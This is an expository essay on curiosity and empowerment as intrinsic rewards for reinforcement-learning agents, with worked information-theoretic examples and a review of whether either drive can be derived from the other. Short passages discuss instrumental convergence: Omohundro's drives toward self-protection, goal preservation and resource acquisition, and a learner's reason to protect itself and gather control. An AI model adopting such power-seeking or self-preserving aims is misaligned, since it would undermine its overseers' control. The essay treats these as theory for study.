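# Curiosity and empowerment as intrinsic motivations: whether one can be derived from the other

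## What curiosity and empowerment are

Curiosity and empowerment are two drives that researchers build into artificial agents, and that some also attribute to animals and people. A curious agent earns reward for learning about its world or encountering something new. An empowerment-seeking agent earns reward for being able to affect its own future, whether or not it uses that ability. Both are forms of intrinsic motivation because the reward is calculated from the agent's own experience or model of the world, rather than from a task set by someone else. The two drives often favour the same behaviour, since an agent that understands its surroundings can usually do more in them, and an agent with more options can usually find out more. Some writers conclude that a good enough planner needs only one of the two drives and would acquire the other as a means to it. Whether they are right depends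 on how one defines curiosity and on what counts as deriving one drive from another.

This work is usually set in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. A designer normally supplies the reward, such as the score in a game. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) calls this kind of reward extrinsic. It illustrates the difference between extrinsic and intrinsic motivation with two students doing the same mathematics homework, one of whom wants the grade while the other finds the work interesting. Intrinsic rewards are useful in practice because they give an agent something to learn from when extrinsic rewards are rare. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the player scores only after a long sequence of particular moves, which an agent that tries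 moves at random almost never finds.

### Entropy and mutual information

Both drives take their mathematics from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication over noisy lines. Entropy is the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone has seen it. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair die log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, and a coin with heads on both sides 0. Mutual information is the average amount that one variable reveals about another:

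I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. If X is a fair coin toss and Y is a copy of it, the mutual information is 1 bit. If X and Y are tosses of two separate coins, it is 0. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it does not distinguish cause from effect. For example, a barometer carries information about the weather, but turning its needle does not change the weather.

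### Four members of the curiosity family

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) defined curiosity as the desire to improve a world model, which is the agent's learned description of what follows from what. Four common rewards encourage this improvement, some more directly than others.

The crudest is novelty, a reward for reaching states that the agent has rarely visited. With N(s) for the number of visits to state s, the present one included, a simple version is

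r = 1 / N(s)

and other functions that fall as N rises would do as well. There is a statistical case for counting. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, kept a counter for every pair of state and action, and noted that an upper bound on the error of the agent's estimates shrinks in proportion to one over the count. Rarely tried actions are therefore the ones with the least certain consequences. But a count takes no notice of how much there is to learn. A door that always opens needs one trial, and a loaded die needs hundreds.

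Prediction error looks at the model itself. The agent forecasts its next observation, x̂, compares the forecast with what arrives, x, and collects the squared difference:

r = ‖x − x̂‖²

Schmidhuber's first curious systems, from 1990, used a reward of this kind. As the model learns, its errors shrink and so does the reward, and the agent moves on to something else, which Schmidhuber likened to boredom. But Schmidhuber (2008) acknowledges in *Driven by Compression Progress* that the early design optimistically treated a high error as a sign that the predictor was about to improve. If the world contains irreducible noise, which no amount of learning can predict, the error stays high and the agent never moves on.

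Information gain avoids this by measuring the change in the agent's beliefs. Let θ range over the possible descriptions of how the world works, and let the agent hold a probability p(θ) for each. After taking action a and observing o, it revises these to p(θ|a,o). The gain is the divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

D = Σ p(θ|a,o) log₂ [ p(θ|a,o) / p(θ) ]

An agent choosing its next action does not yet know what it will observe, so it averages D over the observations it considers possible, weighted by probability. This expected gain is the mutual information between the next observation and the unknown θ.

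Storck and colleagues gave their agent a related reward, computed from changes in its estimated frequencies, and tested it in a world of 100 states and 100 actions. Ninety-nine of the states behaved predictably. The last sent the agent to a random state whatever it did, so it was the only state where the odds took long to estimate. The agent learned to go there by the shortest route. The true odds had a total entropy of 460.5 (in natural-logarithm units), and the agent's estimates reached 459.0 after 26 million trials, while an agent moving at random needed 1.6 billion trials to get that close. The world suited the method, and random search is a weak baseline, as Storck and colleagues suggest by calling for comparisons with better ones.

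Learning progress, the last of the four, is the rate at which the agent's predictions improve. Schmidhuber proposed it in 1991 as the cure for prediction error: a second module learns to anticipate how much the world model will improve, and the agent goes where it expects improvement. In a test world of 100 states, partly random and partly deterministic, the model's error fell up to ten times faster than under random search. The later version counts bits. Write C(m, h) for the number of bits that model m needs to describe the whole history h of the agent's observations. Then

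r = C(old model, h) − C(new model, h)

and the reward goes by the name of compression progress. Both models have to describe the same history, or else an easy stretch of observations would pass for learning. Suppose an agent has stored a thousand flashes of a lamp that alternates between red and green. At first it records each flash separately, at a cost of 1,000 bits. When it hits on the rule, the record shrinks to perhaps 40 bits, the agent collects 960, and after that the lamp has nothing more to offer. Schmidhuber points to two opposite cases of boredom, an agent sitting in the dark and an agent facing a screen of white noise. The first has nothing left to compress and the second has nothing it could ever compress.

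Progress in this sense depends on the learner as much as on the world. A program that only tallies frequencies will never get better at predicting the digits of π, because they look random to it. A program that searches through short programs might find the rule that generates them and earn a very large reward. Information gain instead assumes an ideal reasoner that updates every probability correctly, which makes it easier to analyse but, except in small worlds, much harder to compute.

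Two toy cases distinguish the four rewards. In the first, a lever always lights the same lamp, either red or green, and before the first pull the agent gives each color a probability of one half. In the second, the agent flips a coin it knows to be fair. For prediction error, one outcome counts as 0 and the other as 1, and the agent forecasts 0.5 when it cannot tell which will occur. Learning progress here counts only the bits needed to encode the observations, not the length of the model.

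| Reward | Lever, first pull | Lever, second pull | Fair coin, each toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, 1/N | 1 | 1/2 | falls as visits mount up |
| Prediction error | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Information gain | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

An agent that knows a coin is fair gets 1 bit of surprise from every toss, where surprise is −log₂ of the probability the agent gave to the outcome. It learns nothing from the tosses because it already knew the odds. It can learn from a coin of unknown bias. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset, the first toss gives an expected gain of about 0.28 bits of information about the bias, and later tosses give less and less.

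The lever's 1 bit is information gain measured as a change in the agent's beliefs. The 1995 agent would have earned nothing from the lever, because its formulas return zero on a first trial and wherever the outcome never varies. So even among measures of information gain, the choice of formula changes what the agent is rewarded for.

### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, of the University of Hertfordshire, introduced empowerment in 2005. They wanted a quantity that could guide an organism in any situation without reference to a particular task, and they started from examples: sugar around a bacterium, rank in a group of chimpanzees, money in the bank, and mobility in the board game Othello, where players do well to keep many moves open. In each case more of the good thing means more that one could do if one wanted to. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All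 Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, turned this into a formula by treating action as communication. The agent's next n actions are the signal, the world is the line, and the agent's own sensors, n steps later, are the receiver. Empowerment is the capacity of that line, the most information that it could carry if the agent chose its signals as well as possible:

E(s) = max over p(a₁…aₙ) of I(A₁…Aₙ; S′ | s)

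Here s is the present state, S′ is the state the agent senses after n steps, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions over sequences of n actions. Because the agent chooses its actions freely, the formula measures influence and avoids the problem with the barometer. If the agent cannot sense the full state, S′ is its sensor reading.

When each action has one certain result, the formula for empowerment reduces to log₂ of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. For example, an agent on a grid whose layout it knows might have five moves, one in each of the four directions and one for staying put. From an open cell, it can reach five places in a single move, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, the walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only three places and its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. In a sealed box, every move leaves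 the agent where it began, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose an agent has two buttons, each meant to light its own lamp. If the buttons always work, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. If a button lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, the capacity drops to 0.53 bits, and if either button lights a lamp at random, it is 0, even though the lamps still vary. The lever, by contrast, stops yielding information gain after one pull but gives 1 bit of empowerment for as long as it works, because the agent can distinguish the result of pulling it from the result of leaving it alone.

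An agent's effects add to its empowerment only if the agent can perceive them. In *Empowerment*, a companion paper of the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv give the example of a person who can make a certain neuron in her brain fire. A surgeon might see it happen, but unless the person perceives some result herself, the ability adds nothing to her empowerment. On an open, endless grid, an agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives it an empowerment of 5.93 bits. If the grid contains a movable box whose position the agent can sense, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now move the box as well as itself. If the agent can't sense the box, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. If the box can't be moved, it only gets in the way, and empowerment beside it falls slightly, to 5.86 bits at the lowest.

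Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, so an agent at rest in an open cell has the same 2.32 bits as one moving around in it. An empowerment-seeking agent uses the probabilities that achieve the maximum only to score states. It then moves toward high-scoring states rather than choosing its actions according to those probabilities.

The score also depends on the number of steps, n. With n = 1, an agent in a small locked room can score as high as one in an open field. A larger n lets the score reflect the walls but requires more computation, since five possible moves give nearly ten million sequences of ten actions. But n can also be too large. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) observe in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field's first years, that if the agent can get from any cell of a maze to any other within n steps, all cells score the same and the measure gives no guidance.

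An agent must compute its own empowerment from its world model, so a poor model gives a wrong value. But nothing in the formula rewards the agent for improving the model. Salge and colleagues state that an agent with high empowerment satisfies the measure even if it knows little about its surroundings. They therefore describe empowerment as a complement to curiosity rather than a competitor. Their conclusion concerns empowerment measured one state at a time. It leaves open what a planner would do if it had to secure high empowerment over a long future in a world it did not yet understand.

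### Means, ends and three senses of "derive"

A final goal is one that an agent seeks for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one it seeks because it helps to reach another goal, as a person who wants bread may seek money. Knowledge is a final goal for an agent rewarded for information gain, and control is a final goal for an agent rewarded for empowerment. Either agent might also adopt the other's final goal as an instrumental goal.

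That possibility is an instance of a broader claim. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless something explicitly counteracts them, including improving themselves, protecting themselves from harm, keeping their goals unchanged, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. The claim that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means is now called instrumental convergence. Omohundro's "drives" are instrumental, whereas curiosity and empowerment are final goals when a designer writes them into the reward. Several of the drives have something close to empowerment in common, because resources widen an agent's options and a destroyed agent has none.

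When someone says that curiosity derives from empowerment, or the other way round, they may have any of three things in mind.

Saying that one drive can be derived from the other may mean that a planner with one would act as if it had the other. Jacob Cannell makes this kind of claim when he argues that each drive is a means to the other. Whether it is true depends on the planner and the world. An agent that counts reward only one step ahead has little reason to pursue anything as a means to later reward, and an agent that already understands its world has no use for curiosity.

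Saying that one motivation can be derived from the other may mean that one formula is a special case of the other. For example, in a world without noise, the general formula for empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of reachable states. Such a claim needs a proof, and it doesn't depend on what planners do. A person who wants bread seeks money to buy it, even though money isn't part of the definition of bread.

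Or they may mean that selection for one drive produces agents with the other built in. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with pain. An animal that touches fire pulls away because it feels pain, without working out how the burn will affect its chances of survival. Evolution, which selects for survival, has given it an aversion to pain. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, suggest that a general quantity like empowerment might guide organisms where they have no more specific drive, and might develop into specialised drives over generations. Klyubin and his co-authors had remarked in 2005 that agents bred for empowerment would behave as though they maximised it, without needing to compute it. For living things this remains a hypothesis, and Salge and colleagues present it as one.

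When further knowledge brings no control, an agent that learns only as a means to control will stop learning, while one that selection has given a built-in curiosity will continue.

A drive that can be derived from another in a planner's behaviour may still be useful in training. Schmidhuber considered this question in 2008 for curiosity and external reward. Theorists had already described universal learners, programs that are mathematically optimal given enough computation, and these would discover curiosity for themselves wherever it helped. Schmidhuber argued for building curiosity in anyway, because real agents can perform only a limited number of operations per second and rarely receive external rewards, so learning to be curious from scratch could take a very long time. He admitted to assuming that a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks. That assumption does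 not always hold, since in experiments that Storck and colleagues describe, exploration sped up the pursuit of external reward in one environment and slowed it down in another.

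## Whether either definition contains the other

Two simple situations show that the formulas for curiosity and empowerment measure different things. In the first, an agent with five moves stands on an open grid whose layout it knows completely. Its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, but its information gain is 0 because it can learn nothing from moving. In the second, an agent sits in a locked room where nothing it does has any effect, so its empowerment is 0. A screen shows digits one at a time from a list fixed in advance. The agent has never seen the list and considers all ten digits equally likely at each position, so each new digit brings log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of information gain. The list has to be fixed so that it counts as part of how this world works. If the digits were random with known odds, like tosses of a fair coin, the agent would learn nothing from them.

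The remaining two cases are a sealed box that the agent knows to be empty and the open grid with the screen visible from every cell.

| Situation | Empowerment (one step) | Information gain (per step) |
|---|---|---|
| Known open grid | 2.32 bits | 0 |
| Locked room with screen | 0 | 3.32 bits |
| Known sealed box | 0 | 0 |
| Open grid with screen | 2.32 bits | 3.32 bits |

Information gain does not determine empowerment, since the known grid and the sealed box both have a gain of 0 but their empowerment differs by 2.32 bits. Empowerment does not determine information gain either, since the screen changes the grid's information gain but not its empowerment. The two quantities can also rank situations differently. The known grid has more empowerment than the locked room but less information gain. The first two comparisons also show that prediction error and empowerment do not determine each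 other. They show the same for compression progress if the list has a pattern that the agent can find, as the digits of π do, because a patternless list never gets any shorter to store.

### One template for both drives

The two formulas do resemble each other. Both are mutual informations, and the agent's next observation, O, appears in both. Information gain pairs O with θ, the unknown description of how the world works, and empowerment pairs it with the action A. A standard identity called the chain rule adds the two:

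I(O; A, θ) = I(O; A) + I(O; θ | A)

The maximum of the first term on the right is empowerment, and the second term is expected information gain. On the grid with the screen, five places and ten digits make 50 possible observations. When all are equally likely, the total is log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits, with 2.32 from the action and 3.32 from the list of digits. Both drives are parts of this total, but neither contains the other.

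Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, worked out a much more general template. They divide an agent's situation into its inputs, x, and other variables, z, which may be its actions, its skills, its estimate of the present state or the parameters of its world model. One probability distribution, p, describes how x and z actually behave together. A second, the target τ, serves both as the agent's model of the world and as a statement of what it prefers. The agent adjusts its beliefs and its actions to bring p closer to τ. The distance between them is the same kind of divergence that defines information gain, and it splits into two parts:

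KL[p(x,z) ‖ τ(x,z)] = E KL[p(x|z) ‖ τ(x)] − E[log τ(z|x) − log p(z)]

KL stands for the divergence and E for an average. The first part measures how far the inputs are from the preferred ones. The agent tries to make the second part large. This part is a lower bound on the mutual information between x and z, and equals it when the target predicts z from x perfectly.

The meaning of the second part depends on z. If z is the parameters of the world model, the second part is expected information gain. If z is the agent's actions, the second part is a form of empowerment, provided that the target links actions to inputs. A target that treats them as independent leaves only the randomness of the actions. In the locked room, the first choice of z gives 3.32 bits and the second gives 0. A designer who wants both drives has to include both variables, and the objective then has a term for each.

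The empowerment in this template also differs from the original. Klyubin and his co-authors measured what an agent could do, which Hafner and colleagues call potential empowerment. Hafner and colleagues instead measure realized empowerment, which is how much influence the agent exerts under the policy (its rule for choosing actions) it actually follows. An agent that always stays put in an open cell has 2.32 bits of potential empowerment but 0 bits of realized empowerment, because an action that never varies carries no information.

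Another difficulty with treating the terms of this objective as drives is that the first part of the divergence also contains the mutual information between x and z, with the opposite sign, and so works against the second. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), a thesis that decomposes the same objective independently, finds that the whole divergence is an upper bound on a simpler one, the divergence of the agent's inputs from its preferred inputs. The two are equal when the target predicts z perfectly, and it then no longer matters what z was.

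An objective can include empowerment as a term and still favour a situation that offers none. Suppose an agent must choose between a lamp it can switch on or off and a screen that shows one of four patterns at random. The lamp offers 1 bit of empowerment and the screen offers none. If the agent has no preference among inputs, minimising the divergence means maximising the entropy of the inputs, which is at most 1 bit for the lamp and 2 bits for the screen. The agent should therefore choose the screen, even though it can't control the patterns and, if it already knows the odds, learns nothing from them.

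Hafner and colleagues present their template as a way to compare and invent objectives, and they report no experiments. They acknowledge that the template can describe any system if the target is unrestricted, so the fact that curiosity and empowerment both fit it is weak evidence of a special connection between them.

### Expected free energy

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience, developed chiefly by Karl Friston, in which perception and action both serve to minimise a single quantity called free energy. When such an agent plans, it scores each policy π, here a sequence of actions, by the free energy it expects to result:

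G(π) = E[−log P(o)] − I(s; o | π)

P(o) expresses the agent's preferences as a probability for each outcome o, so the first term is small when the agent expects outcomes it prefers. The second term is information gain about the hidden state s, which the agent cannot observe directly. A further term rewards information about the parameters of the agent's model. Researchers call this term "novelty", although it measures information gain rather than visit counts.

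In *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020) simulated a rat in an 8-by-8 maze where some cells gave mild shocks. The rat knew where its moves would take it but not where the shocks were, and it had no preferred location. It visited nearly every cell in 64 moves. When the simulation scored only how well outcomes matched the rat's preferences, the rat returned to its starting cell after one move and stayed there. Information gain therefore drove the exploration, and control played no part. The rat could reach the same cells after exploring as before, so its empowerment over its position had not changed.

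In an appendix, Friston's group nevertheless calls empowerment a special case of active inference that results when every policy carries the same risk, meaning that their expected outcomes diverge equally from preferred ones. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, quotes this claim and tries to explain it. He argues that active inference, empowerment and a third principle, maximum occupancy, all require an agent to keep its options varied within some constraint. The constraint in empowerment is that actions must have reliable effects, and in active inference it is that outcomes must fit the agent's model of itself and its world.

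Kiefer's argument begins with expected free energy and removes preferences, which leaves information gain, the mutual information between hidden states and observations. He then reasons that an agent chooses its states by acting, and so in effect maximises the mutual information between its actions and its observations. The locked room is a counterexample to that step. The digits on the list are hidden states that the observations reveal, at 3.32 bits each, but the agent's actions do not affect them.

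Kiefer also argues in the other direction, that empowerment alone yields both a drive for knowledge and a drive for control. His derivation depends on writing the mutual information between policies and observations as H(π) − H(o|π), which subtracts uncertainty about observations from uncertainty about policies. This is an error because both entropies in a mutual information must concern the same variable, as he states earlier in the paper. With his expression, an agent in a sealed box that picks at random among five useless moves would score 2.32 − 0 = 2.32 bits, as much as on the open grid, when the correct value is 0.

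The chain rule gives the correct relation. Policies affect observations only by way of states, so

I(π; o) = I(s; o) − I(s; o | π)

The last term is the information gain in expected free energy, averaged over policies, and it has a minus sign here. For a given total, the more information an observation gives the agent about the state once the agent knows its policy, the less that policy controlled the observation. In this formula, empowerment maximisation does not contain a reward for information gain.

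What Kiefer calls the drive for knowledge is also weaker than curiosity, because it only reduces ambiguity, H(o|s), the uncertainty about what the agent will observe once the state is known. A sensor in a dark, sealed room that always reads "dark" has no ambiguity, but the agent learns nothing from it. Information gain requires observations that are hard to predict before the state is known, as well as low ambiguity.

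Maximum occupancy, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proposed, rewards an agent for the variety of its future actions and states. At each step the agent receives

α H(A|s) + β H(S′|s,a)

where the weights α and β set the importance of varied actions and of varied results. With both weights positive, an agent that knows a coin is fair gets paid for each toss, although it neither learns from the coin nor controls it. As Kiefer notes, making β negative gives an approximation to empowerment, since the agent then seeks many actions with predictable results. The approximation is exact if α = 1, β = −1, every action leads with certainty to a different state, and the agent chooses evenly among its actions. It fails in the sealed box, where five useless moves again earn 2.32 bits.

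More applied papers tend to treat these objectives separately. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) computes a policy for each of the three objectives. The empowerment policy is deterministic, while the other two produce behaviour that is more or less varied depending on circumstances. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025), which applies active inference to power among people, uses empowerment to describe control and expected free energy to emphasise the role of information gain.

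### Influence in two directions

Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*, treat curiosity as a flow of information from the world to the agent and empowerment as a flow from the agent to the world. They call the two drives "semantically orthogonal" but use the same forward model to compute both rewards. This model is a network that predicts the next state from the present state and action.

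Magrans de Abril and Kanai define the curiosity reward as the forward model's error minus the weighted error of a second model, which is also given the agent's next action. The subtraction steers the agent toward places that are hard to predict but already somewhat familiar. Their empowerment reward is the spread of next states that the forward model predicts for random actions, minus the forward model's error for the action the agent actually takes. The forward model's error therefore raises the curiosity reward and lowers the empowerment reward. The empowerment reward also requires the forward model to be known already, so they let the curious agent train it first, but the definitions of the two rewards remain separate.

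Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give the flow from world to agent a precise definition. They call it plasticity, and it measures how much an agent's observations influence its actions. If the agent acts first and then observes, in turn, the influence over n steps is

I(O → A) = Σᵢ I(O₁…Oᵢ₋₁; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

The term for each action Aᵢ is the information that the observations so far give about it beyond what the earlier actions already gave. Plasticity is the largest value of this sum over a chosen set of environments, which may contain only one. An agent that follows a fixed sequence of actions, such as repeating the same one, has zero plasticity. The full definition can also pair any window of observations with any window of actions.

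Plasticity measures how much an agent's observations influence its actions, and empowerment measures the influence of its actions on its observations. An agent maps a history to an action and an environment maps a history to an observation, so they differ mathematically only in name. Abel and colleagues conclude that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. If Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Bob's plasticity is exactly how much Alice's moves influence his.

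Empowerment and plasticity also provably limit each other. Empowerment measures the influence of actions on observations, and plasticity measures the influence of observations on actions. Their sum is the mutual information between the action and observation sequences, which cannot exceed the entropy of either sequence. An agent with two actions and two possible observations therefore has at most 10 bits of plasticity and empowerment combined over ten steps. For some agents and environments, one of the two reaches the limit and the other is 0.

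Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of n + 1 rooms, each with a light and a lever. In room i, numbered from 0, pulling the lever changes the light with probability i/n, and otherwise the light depends on a coin flip. The mouse has complete control of the light in the last room and none in the first, where it can learn the most about the coin from the light. The limit applies only when both quantities cover the same stretch of time, so a mouse could spend an hour controlling the light at one end of the corridor and the next hour learning from it at the other.

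Plasticity differs from curiosity, so this result doesn't prove that curiosity and empowerment compete. Plasticity concerns what an agent does in response to its observations, regardless of what it learns from them. A thermostat in a house with unpredictable temperatures is plastic because its readings determine when it switches the heating on, but it learns nothing. Conversely, Abel and colleagues point out that plasticity is always 0 in a deterministic environment, because nothing in it could have happened otherwise. The locked room is deterministic once someone has fixed the list, so a single digit there gives 3.32 bits of information gain and no plasticity.

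Abel and colleagues suggest a variant that measures the influence of observations on the agent's internal state, such as its memory. This is closer to learning but still not the same. An agent that records the tosses of a coin it knows to be fair stores 1 bit per toss but learns nothing about how the coin works.

The limit on the sum of plasticity and empowerment does not apply to the sum of curiosity and empowerment either. On the grid with the screen, the agent has five actions, so plasticity and empowerment can total at most log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits per step, but information gain and empowerment total 5.64 bits.

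### From a shared objective to a redundant drive

Appearing in the same objective does not make one drive a case of the other. Revenue and costs both appear in the formula for profit, but nobody can calculate a firm's costs from its revenue. To show that curiosity contains empowerment, one would have to start from a formula for curiosity and obtain the formula for empowerment by restricting it. Even if Friston's group is right that empowerment is a special case of active inference, that makes it a special case of the whole theory. Information gain is another part of that theory, and two parts of a whole need not contain each other. (The theorem that Hayashi and Takahashi claim concerns an idealised planner, so it belongs with the mathematics of planning.)

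Defenders of a single objective can reply that its value doesn't depend on one definition containing the other. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) argue in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* that a single objective determines how much information is worth relative to other things the agent cares about. A designer can make an ordinary reward-maximiser seek information in a T-shaped maze by subtracting a dollar for visits to the middle, where there is nothing to learn. The exact size of such penalties may not matter in a simple maze, but in a complicated environment, slightly different penalties can produce quite different behaviour, and the designer has little basis for choosing among them. Having the objective set the weight of information against preferences is a real advantage, but the objective must still include the information term, without which the rat in the maze stopped exploring.

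Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, offer a better reply, which sets out to show that exploration increases empowerment and that empowerment makes exploration possible. If so, a designer might not need to add curiosity as a separate objective, because an agent trying to increase its empowerment would have to explore.

Gaining information can increase an agent's empowerment. For example, an agent might have two buttons and two lamps, connected by wires that are equally likely to run straight or crossed. Before its first press, it cannot predict which lamp a button will light, so its empowerment, calculated from what it knows, is 0, and a press offers 1 bit of information gain. One press reveals the wiring. After that, information gain is 0 and empowerment is 1 bit. In the locked room, by contrast, the agent can learn the entire list of digits and still have no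 empowerment.

In *Artificial Agency Program*, a research agenda that has yet to report results, Csaky (2026) takes learning progress as the agent's core objective and defines empowerment and plasticity separately, as things to measure. He hypothesizes that, for agents with limited resources, changes that increase learning progress also tend to increase useful control, and vice versa, over a substantial range of tasks. The strength of this claim is about right. He describes it as weaker than strict equivalence and allows for exceptions in both directions, where an agent can predict something it cannot control or control something from which it has nothing to learn. He would count it as evidence against the hypothesis if better prediction did not improve control on important tasks.

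## The argument that each drive is a means to the other

Neither drive's formula contains the other's, but an agent with one drive may do much of what an agent with the other would do if it finds that learning helps it gain control, or that control helps it learn. Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, makes this claim in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) as part of a proposal that AI systems should aim to empower people. He also wants to show that much of what people value comes from a single source.

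Cannell's case begins with evolution. Natural selection favours those who leave offspring, but a person may not have children until age 32, a span he estimates at about 100 billion cycles of the brain's fastest rhythms. A brain that runs on 20 watts cannot plan that far ahead. He argues that it pursues empowerment instead, because empowerment is useful for almost any distant goal, and that curiosity, social status and even fun derive from it. He makes an exception for sexual attraction and for the love and empathy that bind people to family and allies.

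### From empowerment to curiosity

Cannell's argument about curiosity is short. An agent that predicts the future better will generally be able to steer it better, so curiosity is "a convergent subgoal of empowerment". Written out in full, the argument needs six premises:

1. The agent wants as much control as it can get over a long future, and not only at the next step.
2. It chooses actions by predicting their results with its world model.
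3. Its world model is incomplete, and exploring would improve it.
4. A better world model would let it reach, and stay in, states where it has more control.
5. It can foresee this improvement and take it into account when it compares plans.
6. The control it expects to gain later is worth the time and risk of exploring now.

If all six hold, the agent will explore, and an observer could easily take it for a curious one.

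Cannell points out an apparent contradiction in the argument. Control makes the world more predictable, while some curiosity rewards, such as prediction error, increase when the agent is surprised. He resolves this by proposing that intelligent agents first seek surprises, then seek control, and finally exploit the control they have. An agent can accept surprises early on to have fewer later, but only if it takes into account rewards far enough in the future.

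The premise that knowledge improves control has some mathematics behind it. Salge and colleagues report a proof that an agent which can tell what condition the world is in has, on average, at least as much empowerment as one which cannot:

E(condition unknown) ≤ Σ p(k) E(k)

Here k ranges over the possible conditions and E(k) is the agent's empowerment when it knows that k holds. Suppose an agent has two buttons and two lamps. It is equally likely that each button lights its own lamp or that both buttons are broken and light a lamp at random. An agent that doesn't know which is true expects a button to light the right lamp three times in four, which gives it 0.19 bits of empowerment. Once it has tested the buttons thoroughly, it has 1 bit if they work and 0 if they don't, an average of 0.5 bits. Testing therefore raises the agent's empowerment on average, although it lowers it if the buttons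 are broken.

The inequality still holds when knowledge makes no difference, as in the locked room with the screen. The proof therefore supports curiosity about whatever affects the results of the agent's own actions, and it leaves out what the agent gives up to find things out. Cannell's word "generally" fairly describes how far the premise holds.

### From curiosity to empowerment

The opposite argument is an application of Cannell's broader claim that power helps with nearly all final goals. If learning is the final goal, it runs as follows:

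1. The agent wants to learn as much as it can in total over a long future.
2. It can learn only for as long as it survives with working sensors and memory.
3. Its immediate surroundings will eventually have nothing more to teach it.
4. To go on learning, it must reach new places or run new experiments, and both require control.
5. It can foresee all this, and the learning it expects to gain later is worth the learning it puts off while it acquires control.

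A geologist who is curious about the seabed has a reason to raise money for a submarine, and an agent that wants to learn has a similar reason to protect itself and collect tools.

Salge and colleagues offer an apparent counterexample. They ask whether one would rather be rich or poor, healthy or sick, free or imprisoned. Each condition offers some interesting new experience, yet people agree on which they prefer, and Salge's group takes this as a sign that people value being prepared as well as learning. But a curious agent with a long planning horizon would also choose freedom, because although prison is full of new experiences in the first week, a free person has far more to learn from over the following ten years. The example does separate the two drives in an agent with a short planning horizon.

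A bigger difficulty is that the control a learner needs may be much narrower than empowerment. An astronomer has to be able to point the telescope but gains nothing, as an astronomer, from being able to move the stars. If the list of digits in the locked room were endless, an agent rewarded for information gain could stay there forever and need nothing except a working screen. The argument shows that curious agents will often seek some control, but it gives no reason to expect them to maximize it.

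Both arguments can be sound at once, just as exercise can improve health while good health makes exercise easier. So a proof that one drive serves the other would not establish which is more basic.

### High control in a poorly known world

Several researchers on intrinsic motivation have doubted that empowerment leads to exploration. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) recount the dispute in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*. Schmidhuber objected in 2010 that the empowerment agents built so far had received accurate world models from their designers. He suggested that empowerment would not have led them to build such models, because maximising empowerment does not imply maximising information gain. Salge's group later speculated that pursuing empowerment could drive an agent to improve its model, because it has to model its environment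 accurately to control what it will sense. Massari and colleagues tested this conjecture in small grid worlds and found support for it, which they regard as preliminary.

The conjecture comes from the same survey in which Salge and colleagues call empowerment a complement to curiosity. The two positions are compatible if they apply to different agents. The earlier description concerns agents that already know the dynamics of their environment and use empowerment to identify good states, while the conjecture concerns an agent that has to learn those dynamics as it looks for control.

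Even so, such an agent may learn very little. Cannell gives the example of a world made of text that has an echo command, which returns whatever the agent types. If the agent has 26 letters to choose from, the echo gives it log₂ 26 = 4.70 bits of empowerment per letter, the most that 26 actions can give. Once the agent has found the command, nothing else in that world can raise its empowerment per letter, so it has no reason to learn about the rest. A mirror has a similar effect in a world with vision. To fix this, Cannell proposes measuring the agent's influence on the state of the world instead of on its sensors. The agent then has more to learn about, but it also needs a good model of the world before it can compute its empowerment.

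Ignorance can also drive an empowerment-seeking agent away from the unknown. Salge and colleagues note that if the agent's model of a state is very uncertain, the uncertainty acts like noise and lowers the empowerment that the agent calculates for that state. An agent that plans ahead might respond by investigating. But Salge and colleagues also describe a simpler controller that always takes the action with the highest expected empowerment at the next step, and this controller will go somewhere familiar instead.

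Salge's group leaves open how an agent could distinguish a random state from one it has not learned about yet. Investigation is useful only in the second kind of state. To tell the two apart, the agent has to estimate its expected information gain. So even if empowerment is the only reward, an agent that explores intelligently has to calculate something very close to a curiosity reward.

### What an untrained agent cannot foresee

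Cannell argues that curiosity is a subgoal of empowerment because an untrained agent cannot yet predict the consequences of its own actions. To steer toward empowered states later, he says, it must first learn to use its body and then explore the world.

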